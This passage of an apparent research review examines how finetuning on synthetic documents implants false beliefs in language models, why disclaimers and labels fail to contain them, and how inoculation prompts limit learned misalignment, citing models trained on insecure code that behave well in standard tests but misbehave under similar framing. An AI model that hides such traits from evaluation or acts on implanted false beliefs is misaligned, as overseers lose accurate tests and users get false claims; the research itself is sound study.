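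The control cannot remove every difference, since documents about a false claim may also be more dramatic than documents about a true one. Slocum and colleagues examined what one adversarial probe had used with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many separate features that people can try to interpret. Besides features related to truth, they unexpectedly found features active on hypothetical scenarios, which lowered the probe's score, and features active on ordinary, conventional content, which raised it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than web pages did, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this.

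The hypothetical feature is intriguing because the documents never presented the claims as hypothetical. The model may have represented some of them partly as things one might imagine, even though it affirmed them in its answers. That would count against the strong form of the hypothesis, but it is only one way to interpret the feature's label.

Disclaimers would make adversarial probes even harder to interpret. A model trained on labelled documents could remember that the claim about the Tarvel Bridge collapsing came from a page with a warning, and that might be enough for a probe to separate the claim from ordinary facts. The strong form allows for this, since it treats the qualifier as an extra fact about the document. So even if a probe could separate the two, that would not show that the model had understood the claim to be false.

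### Looking for words such as "false"

Sutradhar and Roger tried a method that needs no labelled examples of true and false statements. A Jacobian lens translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they are pushing the model towards. If h is the list of activations at layer l, the lens multiplies it by a matrix J_l, which approximates the effect of those activations on the model's final layer. The model's own last steps then turn the result into a score for each token:

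scores = U · norm(J_l h).

Here "norm" rescales the numbers, and U is the matrix the model normally uses to convert its final activations into token scores. The researchers took the ten highest-scoring tokens and counted those on a list of words such as "false", "mistaken" and "confusing", in English and Chinese. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the 36 in Qwen3-8B. The idea is that when a model treats a claim as false, such words tend to score highly in these layers, even if the model doesn't write them.

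They put a claim in the prompt's "facts" tag and took readings just after the closing tag, the first point at which the model had read the whole claim.

| Model | Claim in the tag | Average number of falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | False claims implanted in other models | 0.324 |
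| Trained to accept claims in the tag | New false claims | 0.013 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | True | 0.010 |

The original model reacted to false claims but hardly at all to true ones. After finetuning on a false claim, a model reacted to that claim as little as the original had to true ones, but it still reacted to other falsehoods. However, its reaction to claims it had never trained on weakened from 0.534 to 0.324. The weaker reaction to the implanted claim may therefore come partly from a general drop in the model's tendency to treat claims as false.

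The model that had learned to accept claims in the tag showed the same general drop more clearly. When simple false statements appeared in the prompt without the tag, the original model scored 1.74, while the trained model and a version with further training scored 0.31 to 0.34. Inside the tag, the score fell almost to zero.

A low reading could also mean that finetuning had changed the activations too much for the lens to work. To check, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a separate lens to each trained model, and the results hardly changed. A harder problem is that a model might stop preparing words like "false" because it has learned not to object, whether or not it takes the claim to be true.

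The models' behaviour only partly supported the lens. Models with lower readings were more likely to maintain a claim through two rounds of objections. But within the model trained to accept the tag, the reading didn't predict which claims it would maintain (correlation 0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.20 to 0.26).

The correlation was clearer, at −0.37, after the researchers had rewarded the model for using claims without mentioning the tag. Claims with a higher falsity reading were then less likely to survive the objections. The lens therefore seems to measure something relevant to belief, but one low reading is weak evidence about a particular claim.

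### Telling real things from invented ones

Sutradhar and Roger also found the general weakening when they tested real and fictional entities using the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. They asked the model whether something was real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. They averaged the result over three wordings and three system prompts.

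They matched each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, such as Hogwarts with Eton College, or the newly invented Draymoor Bridge with the Øresund Bridge. The separation score is again the gap between the two average probabilities of "real".

| Model | Separation, known fiction | "Real" for known fiction | Separation, new inventions | "Real" for new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.002 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
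| Finetuned on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.063 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to accept claims in the tag | 0.985 | 0.009 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

After finetuning on documents about a single false claim, models gave an average probability of about one in three that a newly invented thing was real, compared with less than one in a hundred for the original model. Their confidence in real things did not fall, so they became worse at separating real things from invented ones because they rated the inventions as more likely to be real. Well-known fiction was much less affected, which again suggests that familiarity protects it.

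This change can't come from repeated association between particular words, because the researchers made up the names for the test. A more likely cause is that synthetic documents describe nonexistent people, institutions and studies as real. A model that learns to predict such text may also learn to treat unfamiliar names as the names of real things.

The model trained to accept claims in the tag changed less, even though its training documents covered more than a thousand claims. Each document followed a tag that stated the claim, which may have limited how much training changed the model's treatment of unfamiliar names in general. Its training also included ordinary questions with the original model's answers, which may have had the same effect.

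A disclaimer might offer similar protection. Researchers could test this by finetuning one copy of a model on plain reports of the Tarvel Bridge's collapse and another on the same reports with a disclaimer, then asking both about the Draymoor Bridge.

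## Why a model may understand a qualifier and still not learn it

The model that Slocum and colleagues finetuned could easily recognise a document with a disclaimer as false when the document was in its prompt, but it still learned the more plausible claims when trained on such documents. The researchers suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training, or uses it and stores the claims anyway. There are at least five more detailed explanations, and more than one could be true.

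| Explanation | A prediction that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Training gives the model no reason to tie a claim to its label. | Text about the same subject without the label or the claim should confine the claim to the label. |
| The model stores the label but doesn't retrieve it when asked about the claim. | A label after the claim should work better than one before it. |
| Training changes the model's ordinary character unless the model is pretending. | The claim should return when the model is told to pretend again. |
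| A model has to learn which labels matter. | Practice with a label on some claims should change what the model absorbs from others. |
| True statements tend to occur together, so the model treats text as true by default. | Obvious falsehoods near a claim should weaken belief in it. |

### No reason to tie the claim to its label

A toy model shows how a claim can escape its label. Its numbers are an illustration and don't come from any real system. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the collapse of the Tarvel Bridge depends on a score z:

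z = a + bx, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here x is 1 when a warning label is present and 0 when it is absent. The number a affects p in every context, while b affects it only when the label is present. At the start, a = −4 and b = 0, so p is 0.018 with or without the label.

The model then trains only on labelled reports of the collapse. Training lowers the loss L = −log p, and the slopes of the loss are

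∂L/∂a = −(1 − p), ∂L/∂b = −(1 − p)x.

Because x is always 1 in this text, the slopes are equal, and each step raises a and b by the same amount. When z reaches 4, a has risen to 0 and b to 4. With the label, p is now 0.982. Without it, only a counts, and p has gone from 0.018 to 0.5. Plain reports would have raised a from −4 to 4 and left b alone, so the share of their effect that survives the label is

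w = (0.5 − 0.018) / (0.982 − 0.018) = 0.5.

The values a = −4 and b = 8 would have fitted the labelled text just as well, and the model would then have given the claim a high probability only when the label was present. But nothing in the data favours that solution. Suppose we add unlabelled text about the bridge in which it does not collapse, and this keeps a at −4. Then b must rise to 8 for z to reach 4 on the labelled text, and p stays at 0.018 when the label is absent, so the claim no longer leaks into unlabelled contexts.

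The same arithmetic gives different results for plausible and absurd claims:

| Starting value of a | p before training | p after plain reports | p after labelled reports, asked without the label | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (plausible) | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.818 | 0.77 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
| −8 (absurd) | 0.0003 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.12 |

The label accounts for half of the rise in the score in every row, but the other half still leaves an absurd claim improbable, much as in the disclaimer experiments. But the toy model leaks too little, because a w of 0.77 for the plausible claims would have been a visible drop.

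It also predicts, apparently wrongly, that a more prominent label would protect better against learning the claim. With x = 3 instead of 1, b would rise three times as fast as a, and p without the label would end at only 0.039. But the "Makebelievistan" label gave no such protection against plausible claims. Perhaps a label that looks strange to a person doesn't produce a stronger signal inside the model.

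The toy model leaves out what the label means, so it would treat "false", "verified" and a random string the same way. It also starts with b at zero, whereas a real model has already learned something about warnings, and it can't generalize from one claim to another. A real model uses billions of weights to predict tokens, and training may not divide a change equally between the general and the label-specific parts.

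### Evidence from inoculation prompts

Researchers have tested how well a prompt confines what a model learns, though mostly with behaviours rather than factual claims. In inoculation prompting, they add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered in English but still often used capitals.

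Their explanation is that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, which leaves less pressure to change the model in general. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea with a score for how much a prompt s raises the probability of a response y to an input x:

A = log π₀(y | x, with s) − log π₀(y | x, without s).

The symbol π₀ stands for the model before training. If A is large, the prompt already accounts for the response, so training doesn't have to build it into the model itself. If b starts at 8 in the toy model, A is 4 and the score with the label is already 4, so training that stops at z = 4 never changes a. A label that starts with b = 0 has an A of 0 and doesn't prevent training from changing a.

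The content of the prompt should therefore matter, and in several experiments it did. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code, which can cause emergent misalignment. A prompt that described the fault in the code prevented much of the misalignment, but a similar prompt that left out the fault and a meaningless trigger did not. In another test, they taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than a direct instruction to use capitals, so a learned association sometimes works but not reliably.

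Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on malicious answers. With random sentences as training prompts, the model learned 97 per cent as much malice as it would have with no prompt, and with neutral instructions, 95 per cent as much. A neutral label in the toy model would have halved the rise in the score, so the leak was again larger in the real model.

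In contrast, Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a fixed, arbitrary prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing in contexts without the prompt. Grant and colleagues also found some of this effect. When they tested their models with a system prompt different from the one used in training, much of the remaining malice disappeared, even in some models trained with irrelevant prompts.

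Varying the training prompt seems to weaken its protection. In tests that scored flattery from 0 to 100, Grant and colleagues got 94.1 with no training prompt, 41.1 when each example had one of three prompts chosen at random, and 5.6 on average when every example had the same prompt. Slocum and colleagues put the same generic disclaimer on every document, which should have helped, but models still learned the plausible claims as true.

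In the toy model, text *without* the label keeps a claim confined to labelled contexts. Sutradhar and Roger's results fit this well, because their model accepted false claims outside the tag until they added ordinary questions to its training. It also fits that the web pages and document tag in standard SDF had little effect on belief, since the web pages weren't about the implanted subject.

In a direct test, researchers would train one model on the reports with disclaimers and on accurate, unlabelled pages about the bridge. They would train a second model on the same pages and on reports without disclaimers, because the accurate pages would also teach the truth by themselves. Only a difference between the two models would show that the disclaimers had helped.

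A model can confine a claim to a label without understanding the label. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented "quarantine" token, then used it in training to contain bad behaviour. The behaviour still appeared under prompts that resembled the training prompt, and often even under negated versions of it. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. In the toy model, b works the same way, since it responds to the presence of a label and not to what a sentence says about it.

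### A label stored but not retrieved

The model may have learned that the report carried a warning but fail to use this when somebody asks about the bridge. This would resemble the reversal curse, the usual name for the one-way learning that Lampinen and colleagues saw with their invented celebrities. When the warning comes first, the model is trained to predict the report from the warning, but never the warning from the report. A question about the bridge starts from the subject of the report, so the model would have to retrieve the warning in the direction it wasn't trained on.

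Krasheninnikov and colleagues found something similar with their random tags. They trained linear probes on the model's activations as it answered questions about an alias, to identify which tag had marked the alias's definition. Guessing would be right half the time. The probes failed when the tag came before the alias, as in the standard definitions, and they also failed to detect whether the alias had been defined at all. They succeeded when the alias came first, followed by the tag and then the name.

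A disclaimer at the top of a report is in the same position as the tags that the probes couldn't detect. Those tags still affected what the model learned, so a label can evidently influence training without leaving a trace that a linear probe can find when the model is questioned. Failed retrieval therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Moving the warning to the end of the document would help test this explanation. The model would then be trained to predict "this report is false" from the report itself, which is close to what a later question requires. The tag experiments suggest that the model still wouldn't learn the warning, because a tag at the end of a definition had little or no effect. But this may not apply to a warning in plain English, which the model can already understand.

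The disclaimers specific to each claim are some evidence against this explanation. Depending on their wording, they may have trained the model to produce the word "false" after the subject, yet it still learned the plausible claims.

When Slocum and colleagues told their models that they had been trained on false claims, belief in those claims fell only slightly. This result doesn't show whether a model can recall warnings from its training, because the documents these models trained on had none. Repeating the test on a model trained on documents with warnings would be more informative, as would asking that model directly whether its sources on the Tarvel Bridge carried a warning.

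### The ordinary character and the pretending one

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked because the training updates went to a "roleplay-like portion of the model's cognition". A warning alone doesn't make the model play a role, so the updates change the character that normally gives truthful answers.

This would explain why warnings failed even in conversations where the assistant read that the information was false and then asserted it in its normal voice. Nobody had proposed a game, so the model could hardly predict the reply by treating it as part of one.

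The mathematics of training offers one way in which this could work. Suppose a layer multiplies its input activations h by a matrix W. For a single token, the update to W is proportional to δhᵀ, where δ measures how the layer's output should change. If the model later receives different activations h′, its output changes by an amount proportional to

δ (h · h′).

An update made in one context therefore carries over to another to the extent that their activations overlap. In the toy model, the activations are h = (1, x), where x is 1 for labelled text and 0 for unlabelled text. The overlap between two labelled texts is 1 + 1 = 2, but between a labelled and an unlabelled text it is 1 + 0 = 1, so half of the change carries over. An instruction to pretend would protect the model if it changed the activations much more than a warning does. Slocum and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

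If the updates did go to a role, the model should repeat the false claims when a prompt brings back that role. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports this pattern for behaviour. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with an educational framing seemed well behaved in standard tests, but misbehaved when the test prompt had a similar framing. Tan and colleagues also found it fairly easy to bring out inoculated traits with the right system prompt.

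A test for factual claims would have to avoid revealing the answer. The system prompt in the pretending experiment contained the whole false story, so a model that saw it again could read the claim there. Researchers could tell the finetuned model to pretend, without saying what to pretend, and then ask about the bridge.

A simpler explanation is that, with the story already in the prompt, the assistant's replies may have been so predictable that the model had little left to learn from them, in or out of the role. Two results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. The specific disclaimers also summarised the story but failed, and the instruction to pretend protected the model less in documents, even though it came with the story there too. Documents contain many details that can't be predicted from a summary, which may explain some of the difference.

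Grant and colleagues defined a "trait direction" as the difference between a model's average activations for malicious and non-malicious answers, then measured how far each training example pushed the activations along it. The average cosine between the push and the trait direction was 0.0145 with neutral prompts and 0.0023 with prompts asking for malice. The prompts asking for malice also made the malicious text easier to predict, as the simpler explanation requires. But when the researchers removed the push along this direction from training, these prompts protected the model just as well. Something else must contribute, possibly the separation between roles.

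On either account, a label would do little to change what a model has already learned. One model already produced malicious answers, scoring 34.3 out of 100, and further training with a single fixed inoculation prompt lowered that score by only 8.7 points on average. If a model has already learned from unlabelled pages that the bridge collapsed, training on labelled copies may do little to undo it.

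### Learning which labels matter

The toy model treats each claim separately, so it can't explain the tag experiments, in which a language model learned from the definitions of some aliases how much to absorb from the definitions of others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms for this, which could work together.

One is gradient alignment. The gradient of an example is the list of slopes that training uses to change the weights. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition and g_q the gradient for a question about the same alias with its answer. After a small training step of size η on the definition, the loss on the question becomes approximately

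L_q(θ − ηg_d) ≈ L_q(θ) − η (g_d · g_q).

Learning a definition also makes the right answer more likely if the gradients for the definition and its question point in similar directions, but if they are at right angles, the model can learn to predict the definition without changing its answer. The hypothesis is that after the first stage of training, the gradients are better aligned for definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag. New definitions with the reliable tag would then influence the answers more.

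The researchers checked this on the new aliases before the model had trained on any of them, and the gradients were indeed more aligned for definitions with the reliable tag. It is less clear why training produces this difference. Earlier research suggests that training on small random batches of examples favours weights for which different batches have similar gradients, though less strongly as batches grow. The effect of the tags did weaken with larger batches, and it almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly all the data. But the model also did worse on everything else, so the larger batches may have harmed learning in general.

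The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different places in its weights, and learn to retrieve from the place that holds the useful ones. New definitions with the reliable tag would be stored there too. Since the probes failed, the model probably doesn't identify the tag first and then decide whether to use the definition. It might still retrieve only from the useful place and get noise for every other alias, but then it would be odd that the probes couldn't detect the difference.

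A more intuitive explanation is that the tags come to mean something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this explanation insightful but doubt that anyone could have used it to predict the results.

Gradient alignment would explain how a model can understand a disclaimer and still learn the claim it applies to. Understanding the word "false" in a prompt is a different skill from reducing a labelled document's effect on later answers. Training develops the second skill only if ignoring such documents has helped the model predict other text. The SDF data included no cases where it helped. Pretraining might have included some, but warnings at the top of long false documents are probably rare on the web, and most hoaxes have no warning.

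The tags slightly changed what the model learned about new people, which partly supports the prediction about practice. None of the other explanations predicts this change.

### A default of truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that true statements tend to occur near each other, as do false ones. A model that recognises one false statement in a text can then better predict the next sentence.

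To support this, they use a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators marked whether each event was certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label had not happened. Two events from the same article were both in this group 0.09 per cent of the time, about twice as often as expected by chance. The association is real but small. It is evidence that denials cluster, which isn't quite the same as false assertions clustering, because the articles themselves present these events as not having happened.

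The researchers then built an artificial language in which each text makes two statements, such as the capital of France followed by Churchill's nationality. With probability ρ, both are correct. Otherwise, both answers are random. With a very large number of possible answers, a model that works out which kind of text it is reading lowers its average loss on the second answer by

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

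This saving is 1 bit when half the texts are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are. If nearly everything a model reads is true, it gains little by checking, so assuming truth is a good strategy and the model might learn it as a default.

A small model trained with ρ = 0.99 learned facts well before it learned when not to rely on them. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the correct answers and gave them with near certainty, even in texts whose first statement was false. Its activations did not separate true texts from false ones until about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time it became less confident of those answers in the false texts. When every training text was true, the separation never appeared.

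The mechanism compares the answer the model has memorised with the one it reads. An absurd claim conflicts with the memorised answer, which is evidence that the surrounding text is unreliable. The model has no memorised answer about an invented bridge, so the comparison can't provide that evidence. This would help to explain why implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge are less firmly held than plausible ones, with or without a disclaimer.

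It also suggests that an obviously false sentence, such as one placing Paris in Japan, might protect a model from false claims better than an accurate warning does. Ravfogel and colleagues found a related effect when prompting an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. After two false statements about which language somebody speaks, the model assigned about 4.5 times less probability to the correct answer for a third such statement than it did after two true ones. This doesn't show whether false sentences also reduce what a model learns from the text around them.

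This is the least complete of the five explanations for why models ignore qualifiers. "Truth" in the artificial language means the answer that appears most often, and none of its texts contains a warning or the word "not". Ravfogel and colleagues present their mechanism as one of several ways a model could come to represent truth. It could explain why a model accepts claims by default, but not why it fails to adjust when a text is explicitly labelled false.

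### The comparison with people

Psychologists have a similar dispute about human belief. Following the philosopher Spinoza, Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people accept a statement as part of understanding it and reject it only in a second step that takes effort. If so, distracted people would keep believing statements they should have rejected. Uri Hasson and colleagues challenged this in 2005 with experiments in which distraction did not make people accept false statements, as long as it was informative to learn that a statement was false.

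Gilbert's account doesn't describe language models well, because they can reject a labelled falsehood while reading it. The problem is in what they retain from training. Hasson's result is a closer parallel, though a loose one, because the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments also had an effect only when they carried information about the answers. A warning that a report is false, with no information about what really happened to the bridge, gives a model little it can use to predict anything else.
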